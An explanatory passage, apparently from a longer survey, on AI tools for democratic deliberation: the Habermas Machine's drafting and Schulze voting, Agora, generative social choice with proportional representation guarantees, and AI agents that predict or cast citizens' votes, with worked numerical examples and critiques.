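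Someone who has written 65 words therefore has a model fill in her ballot in an election among 16 statements, most of which she never sees. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement. It also warns that the model's predictions may be worse for people who write non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

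### Counting the rankings

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Joan are discussing the voting age. Statement A would lower it to 16 for all elections, B would keep it at 18, and C would lower it for local elections only.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | C | B |
| Sam | B | C | A |
| Joan | C | A | B |

Each statement is one person's favourite, so counting favourites produces a tie. But Sam and Joan prefer C to A, and Ruth and Joan prefer C to B, so C beats each of the others by two votes to one and wins.

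Sometimes the majorities run in a circle. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by five votes to two, B to C by five to two, and C to A by four to three. The Schulze method then compares chains of majorities, rating each chain by its smallest majority. The chain from A to C through B has five votes at both steps, while C beats A with only four, so A ranks above C. A also beats B with five votes, while the only chain from B back to A includes C's four-vote majority over A, so A ranks above B too and wins. With three people and three statements, every majority in such a circle would be two to one, and the result would be a tie.

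Under the Schulze method, adding a near copy of a statement also does not hurt the original. A language model that drafts 16 statements may produce several that are almost identical. If people voted only for their favourite, these would split their supporters and let a less popular draft win.

But the rule doesn't guarantee common ground. If three people in a group of five rank the same statement first, it wins even if the other two rank it last. Any compromise has to come from the drafts and the criticisms. An earlier version of the system used other ways of combining preferences, including one that counted only the most dissatisfied person. That method protects minorities better, but it requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and participants could gain influence by exaggerating.

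### Machine and human mediators

Tessler and colleagues ran several experiments on different parts of the process.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439, in 75 groups | The machine's statement or a person's | 56% preferred the machine's, 44% the person's |
| Main experiments | 1,692, in 349 groups | The revised statement or the first one | 64–68% preferred the revised one |
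| Criticism withheld | 245, in 50 groups | Revisions made with or without the criticisms | Groups ranked those made with them higher |
| Opinions only | 372, in 75 groups | Agreement before and after reading each other's opinions | No significant change |
| Virtual assembly | 200 | Agreement before and after using the machine | Rose, as in the main experiments |

For the comparison with human mediators, the researchers picked one member of each six-person group at random, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus for each one the group liked best. The machine beat these amateurs by a modest margin, 56 to 44. No professional mediators took part, and neither the machine nor the humans could revise a statement in response to criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to like longer statements. But participants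 still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly when the researchers corrected for length.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. In their paper's summary, the researchers also report that these judges rated the machine higher for "perceived fairness". In the detailed results, however, the judges' ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarising.

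The experiment on withheld criticism tested whether people preferred the revised statements simply because they had worked for them. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that was not given them. Groups preferred the statements that took their criticisms into account, which is good evidence that the criticisms themselves improved the text.

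### How far people moved

Before and after the discussions, participants rated how much they agreed with a fixed position, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group split four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), and one split three to two scores 20 (60 − 40).

The agreement score rose by about eight points on average. It rises by 40 points when one person in a group of five switches to the majority side, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent.

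The researchers also had groups read and rate each other's written opinions without a group statement. Agreement did not rise in these groups, which Tessler and colleagues take as evidence that mediation had an effect that exposure to other views could not produce. They call this condition a direct exchange of views, but participants could not ask questions or reply, and the experiments did not include groups that simply talked. These groups also skipped the round of criticism, so they spent less effort on each issue. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when groups had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, also without a round of criticism. Reading a common statement seems to bring people together, whoever writes it.

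The revised statements moved slightly closer to the minority, while participants more often moved towards the majority. To measure the weight of minority views, the researchers used software that turns each text into 768 numbers, then placed the text on a line between "I disagree" and "I agree". Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

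The weight of 0.36 is encouraging, but it measures only where a text falls between yes and no. A statement could be exactly in the middle and still omit the minority's best reason. The measure is also rough, since it explained only about 41 percent of the variation in how people rated their own positions.

### A virtual assembly without witnesses

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more realistic test, the Sortition Foundation, which also recruited Camden's panel, found 200 people who together matched the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online in groups for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023, and all groups discussed the same nine questions.

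Opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups on five of them:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody seemed to change their mind on Brexit. Tessler and colleagues tested whether bias in the machine's statements had moved the groups, and found no significant link between the statements' slant and the direction in which people moved. With 200 participants, they could have missed a weak link.

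Unlike the panels in Taiwan and Camden, this assembly heard no experts. The share in favour of easier entry for asylum seekers passed 50 percent although nobody had given participants any figures on asylum claims, costs or the current law. They may have learned from each other's opinions through the statements, but the machine couldn't check facts. If several people had believed the same false figure, it could have ended up in the group's statement. Tessler and colleagues recognise this and say any real use should be part of a larger process.

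No public body had to respond to the participants either, and although they could reject a statement, they had no decision to block. They therefore had little reason to bluff. In a real dispute over a bus route, a resident might state a more extreme view than she holds to pull the compromise towards her. The same team's 2026 paper lists this as an open problem, because the system's complexity makes the effects of such tactics hard to predict.

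### Whose time does it save?

In the comparison with human mediators, the machine saved participants almost no reading. They read two statements totalling about 231 words, while the other four opinions in a group of five come to about 260 words, which takes just over a minute to read.

The machine would save much more reading time in a larger group. One person would need about four and a half hours to read a thousand opinions of the same length, but only half a minute to read a 126-word statement. Twenty opinions would come to only 1,300 words, and committee secretaries regularly summarise more than that, so it is hard to believe the 2026 argument by Tessler and colleagues that no human mediator could combine that many. But a human could not read a thousand opinions, draft a statement and revise it within a 15-minute session. Because everyone writes at once, Dahl's 10,000 citizens could all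 contribute in a quarter of an hour.

Someone still has to check the result, and Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement for a thousand people could be bland or even include opinions that nobody had expressed. They propose seating the thousand at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for all ten clusters. This would be much easier to check. A resident could read the ten opinions at her own table, the ten table statements in her cluster, the ten cluster statements and the final text in about 14 minutes, if texts stay the same length. But a view held by one resident in ten might have only one supporter at each table. If every table's statement omits it, the view won't reach the second stage, even though 100 people share it.

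In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make the general case for AI-assisted deliberation. They argue that software can prompt people to reflect, summarise what thousands have written and keep discussions civil, and that each additional participant requires only a little more computing. They would leave the judgements to people and keep language models at a distance from formal decisions. They also don't want AI to speed up the thinking itself, because people need time to understand opposing views and change their minds.

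Organisers get most of the saving. A thousand participants who spend 15 minutes each still give 250 hours in total, however little the mediator costs. *Habermolt* (2026) criticises existing AI mediation because participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes a successor in which AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save participants more time, but they would lose much of the practice in judging that Enríquez and colleagues want to protect.

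Participants in the existing system still exercise some judgement, since they can rank, criticise and reject statements, which Tessler and colleagues stress are only proposals. But they choose among drafts that a model has already selected for likely appeal, and whoever writes a committee's drafts has a good deal of influence over it. One simple safeguard would be to let participants enter their own statements in the final vote. The Schulze method could rank these alongside the machine's drafts, so the group would no longer depend on the machine for its options.

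### Agreeing on a text

Critics doubt that endorsing a statement means people have resolved their disagreement. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, asks in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* whether the machine only finds a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions in place. In the voting-age example, Ruth, Sam and Joan might all endorse a statement that young people deserve a stronger voice and that schools should teach more about politics. The statement would score well, but it wouldn't help an official decide what the voting age should be.

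Some of the machine's results support this suspicion. In 60 percent of cases, participants reported that a discussion had not changed their view. Yet in 67 percent, they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of cases, people preferred the group statement while reporting no change of view. The machine may have put their opinion better than they could, or written something broad enough to include it.

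But wording can't explain all the results. The researchers measured agreement with a fixed position, separately from the statement, and people's views on it did move closer together. The machine can also state a disagreement openly. It could write that the group wants better political education but is divided over votes at 16, and Tessler and colleagues count such a statement as common ground. That statement would be more useful to the official than the vague one. But the machine selects the statement it predicts people will prefer, which may not be the more useful one. Enríquez and colleagues, who otherwise support AI mediation, warn that users may prefer agreement to productive disagreement. A deeply divided group may also need several statements instead of one.

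Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, states this criticism most precisely. He argues that researchers cannot tell from rankings of statements whether people took in one another's reasoning or the machine found words that suited everyone, though he doesn't claim that the Habermas Machine's results are wrong. He recommends the Deliberative Reason Index, which researchers have used on citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies, both before and after the discussion. The index then compares every pair of people. If two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.8, their policy rankings should correlate at about 0.8 too. If their policy rankings correlate at 0.8 but their ratings of the considerations at only 0.1, they want similar policies for largely unrelated reasons, and the gap of 0.7 lowers the group's score. People who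 disagree can score well if they disagree about policy roughly as much as about the considerations.

This would be a good and inexpensive test of the Habermas Machine, since it only adds a questionnaire at the start and another at the end. Flechtner's own experiments don't show how the machine would do, because he had newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, deliberate among themselves, while the Habermas Machine starts from the opinions of real people and lets them judge the result. The score of his all-AI groups rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in human assemblies, which is a reason to distrust simulated citizens. Flechtner also suspects that language models are poor at predicting rankings, citing a study of off-the-shelf models. That concern applies less to a model trained on thousands of participants' rankings, and Tessler and colleagues found that their trained system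 did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that was given only instructions.

### Reasons without a conversation

A second objection, which would hold even if the machine's statements were perfect, is that participants don't answer each other directly. When Ruth gives Sam a reason in conversation, he can ask what she means or tell her she is wrong, and she has to answer him or back down. In the Habermas Machine, she writes to a program, and Sam reads a text that merges her reason with three or four others, without knowing which part is hers. Ruth never learns what he thought of it. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not participants in discourse in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on their own norms and changing course. If that is right, nobody in the process has to answer to Ruth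 for the reply she gets.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement the Habermas Machine produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he points out that Habermas did not want people to organise deliberation around reaching a consensus. The machine's name is therefore a little awkward. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design confines people to producing and rating opinions in private. He adds that Google benefits from publicity about a socially useful AI, which may weaken demands for regulation. That is a good reason for a city not to let Google run its consultations, but it doesn't affect whether the experiments were sound.

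Tessler and colleagues reply that privacy has advantages. Human mediators often meet the parties separately too, because people speak more freely when their opponents aren't in the room. Nobody can dominate by talking the most, and a shy person's 65 words count as much as anyone's. Camden's silent audio rooms suggest that this matters. In surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. Sætra is right, though, that the researchers did not measure whether people came to trust or respect each other more. People who have to live with a decision may need that trust and respect more than a well-written statement.

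A city can use both software and conversation. The 2026 paper cites a study of the Stanford platform, the kind Taiwan used, in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. The Habermas Machine could draft a statement after such a discussion, once everyone has heard who holds which view and why. An experiment that randomly assigned groups to the machine, a moderated conversation or both would show what each contributes.

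Oleart and Palomo (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, would still be unsatisfied. Like Lafont and Urbinati, they put mass politics ahead of small panels, and they think technical fixes distract from it. The more immediate danger is that a council could adopt such a system, choose the question itself and publish the result as the residents' common ground. A poll shows how many people disagreed, and letters contain their objections. A polished statement written as "we" can leave out both, which makes it unusually useful for presenting a decision as legitimate because residents were consulted. The council could reduce that risk by publishing the rankings and criticisms with the statement.

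### Agora and learning to compromise

Agora reverses the Habermas Machine's division of labour by having people write the proposals and AI predict who would support them. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to practise finding consensus. One of them, Michiel Bakker, also worked on the Habermas Machine.

An AI interviewer spoke to 90 Americans of varied politics about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones. On Agora, a user drafts a policy and sees the 90 interviewees as avatars on a line, placed by how strongly a language model predicts each would support it. Clicking on an avatar plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person's interview, in which they give experiences and reasons that fit the prediction. The user might find that a $30 minimum wage loses support in states with low living costs, add an exception for those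 states, and watch the avatars move.

Ravi and colleagues tested Agora on 44 university students. Some used the full version, while the others could see how support changed but not who the people were or why they objected. Students with the full version reported significantly better understanding of other perspectives, and their final proposals acknowledged more viewpoints. The result for the proposals is encouraging because it doesn't rely on self-reports. But the sample was small, and the students' average age was 19.

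The avatars are also less reliable than the voices. The model correctly predicted 82 percent of the interviewees' actual votes on the two initial policies, so it would have put about 16 of the 90 on the wrong side. Its predictions may be worse for the students' revised policies, which the interviewees had not voted on. A student can therefore learn to win predicted votes rather than the interviewees' support, particularly as Agora has a leaderboard and the researchers paid a $50 bonus for the most popular proposals.

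Agora shares one weakness with the Habermas Machine, since the people in the recordings can't answer back. Ravi and colleagues accept this and present Agora as preparation for real deliberation. Working through two policies takes 30 to 45 minutes, longer than the Habermas Machine takes, but the student works out the compromise herself and hears the objections in the objectors' own voices. The next test would be to put trained and untrained students in a room with people who disagree with them and see which group writes the better compromise.

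## Choosing a few statements to stand for many opinions

A deeply divided group may need several statements instead of the single one that the Habermas Machine drafts. Generative social choice, a method developed mainly at Harvard, produces a short list of statements that may contradict one another. If the LLM does its part perfectly, the list is mathematically guaranteed not to leave out any large group with a shared opinion.

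Social choice theory is the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. It usually starts from a fixed set of options, such as the candidates in an election. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) wanted to extend it to questions without a preset list of answers. They cite the Brexit referendum, where voters could choose only to stay or leave, although an option in between might have had more support.

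### A fair share of a short list

Suppose *n* people have written their opinions and an official has time to read *k* statements. For each person *i* and each statement *α*, the number *uᵢ(α)* measures how well the statement represents that person. The official could in principle choose any statement that someone could write, including ones no participant has thought of.

The standard that Fish and colleagues set for the list is called balanced justified representation. It divides the people evenly among the *k* statements, so that each statement stands for about *n/k* of them. Let *ω(i)* be the statement that stands for person *i*. The list meets the standard if some even division leaves no group *S*, statement *α* and rating level *θ* for which all of the following are true:

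1. |S| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement.
2. uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in *S*, so they all rate *α* at *θ* or higher.
3. uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in *S*, so they all rate their own statement below *θ*.

The even division prevents a small group from taking up most of the list. Suppose eight people want flats on a site, four want a park, and the list has room for three statements. Without the even division, a list with one statement about flats and two about the park would pass, because everyone would have a statement they like. Under the even division, each statement stands for four people, so four of the people who want flats are assigned a statement about the park and have a valid complaint.

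### Twelve residents and a bus depot

In a small hypothetical example, a council asks twelve residents what to do with an old bus depot. It has time to read three statements, so each must stand for four residents. There are only four possible statements, which the residents rate from 0 to 10.

| Statement | Residents 1–4 | Residents 5–8 | Residents 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Build flats for rent | 9 | 6 | 1 |
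| B. Build flats for sale | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| C. Build both kinds of flat | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| D. Make it a park | 1 | 1 | 7 |

If a rating of 6 or more counts as a vote, A, B and C get eight votes each and D gets four. Majority rule therefore fills the list with statements about flats, although a third of the residents want a park. That list fails the standard, because residents 9 to 12 all rate D at 7 and everything on the list at 2 or below.

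The algorithm that Fish and colleagues propose is "greedy", meaning that it makes the best choice available in each round and never goes back:

1. Among the people who don't yet have a statement, find the statement whose (*n/k*)th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the list and assign it to the *n/k* people who rate it highest.
3. Set those people aside and repeat until the list is full.

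In the first round, the fourth-highest rating is 9 for A, 8 for B, and 7 for C and D. A joins the list and residents 1 to 4 drop out. Among the other eight residents, the fourth-highest rating is 6 for A, 8 for B, and 7 for C and D, so B joins the list and residents 5 to 8 drop out. The last four residents rate A and B at 1, C at 2 and D at 7, so D joins the list. The final list of A, B and D includes the park.

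The proof that this always works is short. If a group of at least *n/k* people all rate some statement at *θ* or higher, the whole group is still waiting at the start of the first round in which one of them gets a statement. At that point, at least *n/k* of the remaining people rate some statement at *θ* or higher. The algorithm picks a statement that does at least as well, so everyone who gets it rates it at *θ* or higher. They include at least one member of the group, so the group has no complaint under the third condition.

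The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only one member of each such group. A group that is one person too small can also lose its statement entirely. Suppose resident 9 now gives the same ratings as residents 5 to 8. After two rounds, three supporters of the park and one supporter of flats remain. With only four residents left, each statement's fourth-highest rating is its lowest, which is 2 for C and 1 for every other statement. So C takes the last place, and the park drops off the list although a quarter of the residents want it. An LLM might avoid this by writing a new statement that all four would accept, such as one proposing flats around a small park.

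### Two tasks for the language model

Nobody can list every possible statement or ask every participant to rate them all, so the algorithm uses an LLM to write statements and predict ratings. The LLM writes each statement to be rated as highly as possible by a group of a given size, drawn from the participants who don't yet have a statement. It also predicts how any one person would rate a given statement. Fish and colleagues prove their guarantee for an LLM that does both tasks perfectly, then test how close a real one comes.

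The researchers used GPT-4 to predict how participants would rate statements. To test it, they gave it a participant's written answers and ratings of five example statements, and had it predict the rating of a sixth. Across 600 such tests, the predictions were typically within one step on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "perfectly". GPT-4 predicted extreme ratings too rarely, but this does limited harm because the algorithm depends on the order of the ratings, not their size.

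Writing the statements was harder for GPT-4. When it wrote for many people at once, the statements tended to be bland, and they changed with the wording of the request and the order of the participants. It did better with small groups of like-minded people. The researchers therefore had it write several candidates in each round and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. This filters out poor drafts, but if GPT-4 misunderstands some kinds of participant, it may write a poor statement for them and predict that they will like it.

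GPT-4 also could not process all the participants' answers at once, so an LLM summarized them before the writing stage. No theorem covers the summarizing step, and LLM summaries often leave out qualifications.

Newer models can read more at once, but the limit also matters in theory. Fish and colleagues prove that if the LLM can consider only an eighth of the participants at a time, the number of requests needed to guarantee representation can grow exponentially with the number of participants. Their proof relies on a contrived case in which every small group has a favourite statement that nobody else likes. Real opinions probably vary along a limited number of dimensions, such as how religious or how economically conservative people are. If so, a random sample is almost always enough, and its size doesn't depend on how many people take part.

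### Five rules for chatbots

Fish and colleagues tried the method in November 2023 with money from OpenAI's programme for democratic input on AI. They asked 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, gender and race, how far chatbots should adapt to each user's preferences. Participants wrote answers to four questions and rated six example statements. The algorithm then produced five statements, each with a rule, a reason and an example. In short, the rules were:

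1. Give users control over how much the chatbot adapts to them and what data they supply.
2. Let users choose whether the chatbot remembers their data.
3. Put privacy and data security first.
4. Avoid false or misleading information.
5. Emphasise privacy and get consent before collecting data.

Four of the five statements are about privacy or control over data. That share is roughly proportional, since 72 of the 100 participants had raised at least one of those concerns without prompting. But an official with time for only five statements might prefer to read about privacy once and have the other three cover different topics.

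The researchers then showed the list to a new sample of 100 people and assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximize the total rating. Of the 100 people, 75 said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". These answers are much better evidence than a model's own predictions because they come from real people.

The pilot doesn't show that the algorithm was responsible for the statements' good scores, because it had no other list for comparison. One of the six example statements, which GPT-4 had written before it saw anyone's answers, proposed that chatbots should always offer an opt-out. In the first sample, 49 people said it captured their opinion "perfectly". Fish and colleagues point out that the two samples answered under different conditions, but the popularity of that statement suggests that five agreeable rules from almost any source might have scored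 well on this topic.

The guarantee protects only groups of 20 or more, so it did not cover the other seven people in the fresh sample. Four of them doubted that companies would respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe. Someone drafting rules for chatbots might learn more from that objection than from a fourth statement in favour of privacy.

### A budget of words

The number of statements is a crude measure of how much an official has to read, since one statement can be ten times as long as another. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a successor also titled *Generative Social Choice*, limit the total number of words instead. If the limit is 160 words for 80 people, each person's share is two words, so a group of 20 can claim a 40-word statement. The algorithm determines the number of statements and the length of each.

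The pilot had needed a specially designed survey. Boehmer and colleagues tested the new version, PROSE, on ordinary text, though with fewer people. They used three sets of 80 online drug reviews, and suggestions from 41 people for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, which came from a discussion on Polis. PROSE ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers compared it with simpler methods. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, included these:

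| Texts | PROSE | One request, with the texts | One request, without the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, extreme and middling ratings only | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

PROSE scored best on every set. But on the obesity drug, GPT-4o came fairly close without seeing any reviews, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.053). GPT-4o also scored higher on this set without the reviews than with them. On a familiar subject, a council could therefore publish a plausible list of residents' opinions without any person or software reading what the residents wrote.

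The scores are uncertain because they came from GPT-4o, given a second set of instructions, and not from the people who wrote the texts. Boehmer and colleagues made this scoring very different from the predictions inside PROSE so that PROSE would not be tested against its own predictions, and they report that the two correlate fairly weakly. This makes the test more independent, but both were supposed to estimate how well a statement represents a person, so at least one of them must do it poorly.

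PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes for each set of 80 reviews. If the reviews averaged 100 words, a person could have read a whole set in about 34 minutes. The method would save a reader time only with far more texts, but Boehmer and colleagues found that the writing step gets worse when it must cover too many people with diverse opinions. Newer models may handle this better.

### Where the guarantee stops

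Boehmer and colleagues also worked out how the guarantee weakens when the LLM makes mistakes. Let *β* be the largest error in a predicted rating and *δ* the largest shortfall in how highly supporters rate a newly written statement. Let *γ* be the share of possible supporters that the LLM's statement is sure to attract, and *μ* a measure of how much of the allowed length it really uses. In the exact version, a group has a complaint if it is large enough and all its members rate another statement at *θ* or higher and their own statement below *θ*. With errors, the full algorithm rules out only complaints from groups that are 1/(γμ) times as large and whose members rate their own statement more than 2β + δ levels below *θ*.

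Suppose ratings run from 1 to 6, *β* and *δ* are both one level, and *γ* and *μ* are both 0.8. A group that should need 20 members then needs 32. The guarantee covers a group that large only if all its members rate the missing statement 6 and their own 2 or below, or the missing one 5 and their own 1. With errors of one level, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap.

This is the worst case, and the algorithm did much better in simulations. But with *γ* and *μ* at 0.85 and errors of one level, 45 percent of the simulated lists failed the exact standard. A city can measure the errors only by asking some participants to rate the statements themselves.

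Even a perfect LLM could represent only the people who took part and the opinions they had expressed. Each participant counts equally, so a campaign that recruits thousands of people is entitled to a larger share of the list. In New Zealand's consultation on the Regulatory Standards Bill, a list of ten statements would have guaranteed a place only to groups of about 2,282 people or more. The list would have needed at least 301 statements to guarantee a place to the 76 supporters and partial supporters.

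The guarantee also doesn't oblige anyone to act on the list. Fish and colleagues report no commitment by OpenAI to follow the five rules, and Boehmer and colleagues say their method should at most inform decisions. A council that had already made up its mind could benefit from the guarantee, because a list described as "provably representative" sounds more authoritative than an official's summary.

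### Can anyone check the list?

Fish and colleagues think the lack of transparency in LLMs may be the biggest challenge for their method. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) argues that people in a democracy should easily be able to repeat the calculation behind a public result. If nobody can do so in practice, nobody can justify the result to the people it affects. An LLM's calculation can involve trillions of parameters, too many for people to repeat it in practice. Grossi accepts LLMs for tasks such as translation, but thinks organisers should perhaps prefer a simpler algorithm when much is at stake, even if it does the job less well.

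For the bus depot, simpler algorithms would do just as well, and anyone could check their results on paper. Suppose residents approve of every statement they rate at 6 or more. One rule that Grossi describes scores a list by giving each resident one point for the first statement on it that they approve of, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third. A list of A, B and C scores 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 14.7. Replacing C with D, the statement about the park, raises the score to 8 × (1 + 1/2) + 4 × 1, or 16, so the rule prefers the list with the park. Another rule counts the residents who approve of at least one statement, which is eight for the first list and twelve for the second. This rule would include the park even if only one resident wanted it, which makes it better for finding unusual opinions.

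These rules can choose only from statements that participants have written. In a large consultation, people also can't vote on every statement, so software has to estimate the result from incomplete votes. Grossi is uneasy about Polis filling the gaps with averages, because this attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Generative social choice goes much further by relying on predicted ratings for statements that participants have never seen.

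Grossi's test is too strict if it applies to every part of a public procedure. An official's summary would fail it too, because nobody can repeat the reading she did before writing it. Her advantages over an LLM are that councillors can ask her why she left something out and hold her responsible for the answer, and that she may notice a letter that changes the whole question. But she follows no published rule about how much space each opinion deserves, and her sympathies may affect the result without her knowing. Users of generative social choice can publish the algorithm, the instructions to the LLM, the rejected statements and the predicted ratings, so only the LLM's internal workings stay hidden. Neither research team compared its lists with lists written by a person, so there is no direct evidence about which represents people better.

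People can also check the list without repeating the calculation. The council could tell each resident which statement stands for her, which would take her about a minute to read, and invite objections. If four of the twelve residents wrote a statement that they all rated at 7, and all rated the statements assigned to them lower, they would show that this division fails, without knowing anything about LLMs. But in a city where 10,000 people took part and the list had ten statements, an objection would need 1,000 people, so only organised groups could make one.

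Fish and colleagues suggest going further by letting participants propose statements alongside the LLM and vote on them in every round, though this would take much more of people's time. If there are only a few dozen letters, an official should read them all. If there are many thousands, it is probably best to use the algorithm for the common opinions, have participants rate the result, and pay someone to look for the rare letters that a proportional list will leave out.

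## AI agents that read, advise and vote for citizens

Generative social choice would help officials read what thousands of people have written. A personal AI agent would help with the other half of the bandwidth problem by reading the plans, reports and bills that citizens don't have time to read. If a city council's papers come to two million words a year, a resident would need about 140 hours to read them. An agent could read them in minutes and tell her which items affect her street.

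An AI adviser explains the items up for a vote to a citizen and may recommend how to vote, but she casts the vote herself. An AI delegate votes on her behalf, using a model of her views, so she can't catch its mistakes before they affect the result, as she can with an adviser. Some designs fall in between, such as an agent that tells her how it plans to vote and goes ahead unless she objects.

### Models that vote on food deliveries

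412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, relies on volunteers to take donated food to hundreds of organisations such as food pantries. A nearby pantry saves the driver time, but one further away may serve poorer people. Lee and colleagues (2019) built WeBuildAI, a system that lets donors, drivers, recipients and staff settle this trade-off. No participant could vote on every delivery, so the participants trained models of themselves to vote instead.

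WeBuildAI predates today's LLMs, and its models are simple. Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients, and a program worked out from their answers how much each person cared about eight facts. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) counts 18 such models and lists travel time, local poverty and weeks since an organisation's last donation among the facts. Many participants answered up to 100 questions, and *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that their models then predicted such choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

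For each donation, every model ranks the organisations, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, as *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains. The rule gives an organisation no points for last place, one for second-last, and so on. Suppose three models rank a pantry first, a church kitchen second and a shelter last, while two others rank the kitchen first, the shelter second and the pantry last. The kitchen wins with 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points to the pantry's 3 × 2 = 6, although three of the five models rank the pantry first. Under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, the pantry would win.

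The models save a great deal of time. For each delivery, a person comparing 300 possible recipients two at a time would need about 2,000 comparisons to rank them. The participants also kept control of the aims, because each of the people affected chose their own λ, the value of a fairer service, which a programmer set in the earlier example of two bus plans.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, according to a summary of *WeBuildAI*. But only a small group took part, and the models used only eight facts, so a driver who has heard that a pantry's freezer is broken can't add that to her model. The charity's dispatchers still manage the deliveries and might catch such a problem.

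### Predicting votes in Brazil

In 2018 César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, proposed what he calls augmented democracy, in which every citizen would train a software agent to vote on separate policies. In an election, voters have to choose a party's whole set of policies, even if they dislike half of them.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether LLMs can predict people's policy choices, a first step towards agents that vote for citizens. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, taken from a set of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six LLMs on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The most accurate, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 77 percent of the time, and several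 others about 70 percent. All six models are now several generations old.

The LLMs usually predicted people's choices better than a simple rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where knowing someone's party helps little.

In the main test, however, the researchers gave the LLMs only details such as a person's age, sex, education, location and politics, and none of the person's own choices. Two liberal men of 26 with master's degrees in Rio de Janeiro would have had identical delegates. The LLMs were therefore predicting the choices of a type of person, and 77 percent accuracy is too low for a vote. If its mistakes were independent, a delegate that accurate would have a 7 percent chance of getting ten votes in a row right.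 Some models' answers also often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

All six LLMs were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without. If LLMs voted on citizens' behalf, these differences would give some groups' votes more weight than others'. Suppose 100 graduates support a plan and 100 non-graduates oppose it, and their AI delegates are right 80 percent of the time for graduates and 65 percent of the time for non-graduates. The graduates' delegates cast 80 votes for the plan and 20 against, while the non-graduates' delegates cast 35 for and 65 against. The plan wins by 115 to 85, although the people are evenly split. In general, an accuracy of *p* shrinks a group's lead to 2*p* − 1 of its true size, so here each non-graduate counts half as much as a graduate.

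### What two hours of interview add

A delegate could know much more about its owner. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, to an LLM and told it to answer as that person would.

These simulated people gave the real person's answer 69 percent of the time on 177 questions from a long-running social survey. Guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81 percent of the time. The usual summary, that the simulations were 85 percent accurate, is easy to misread because 85 percent is the ratio of 69 to 81. For simulations given only demographic details, the ratio fell to 0.71.

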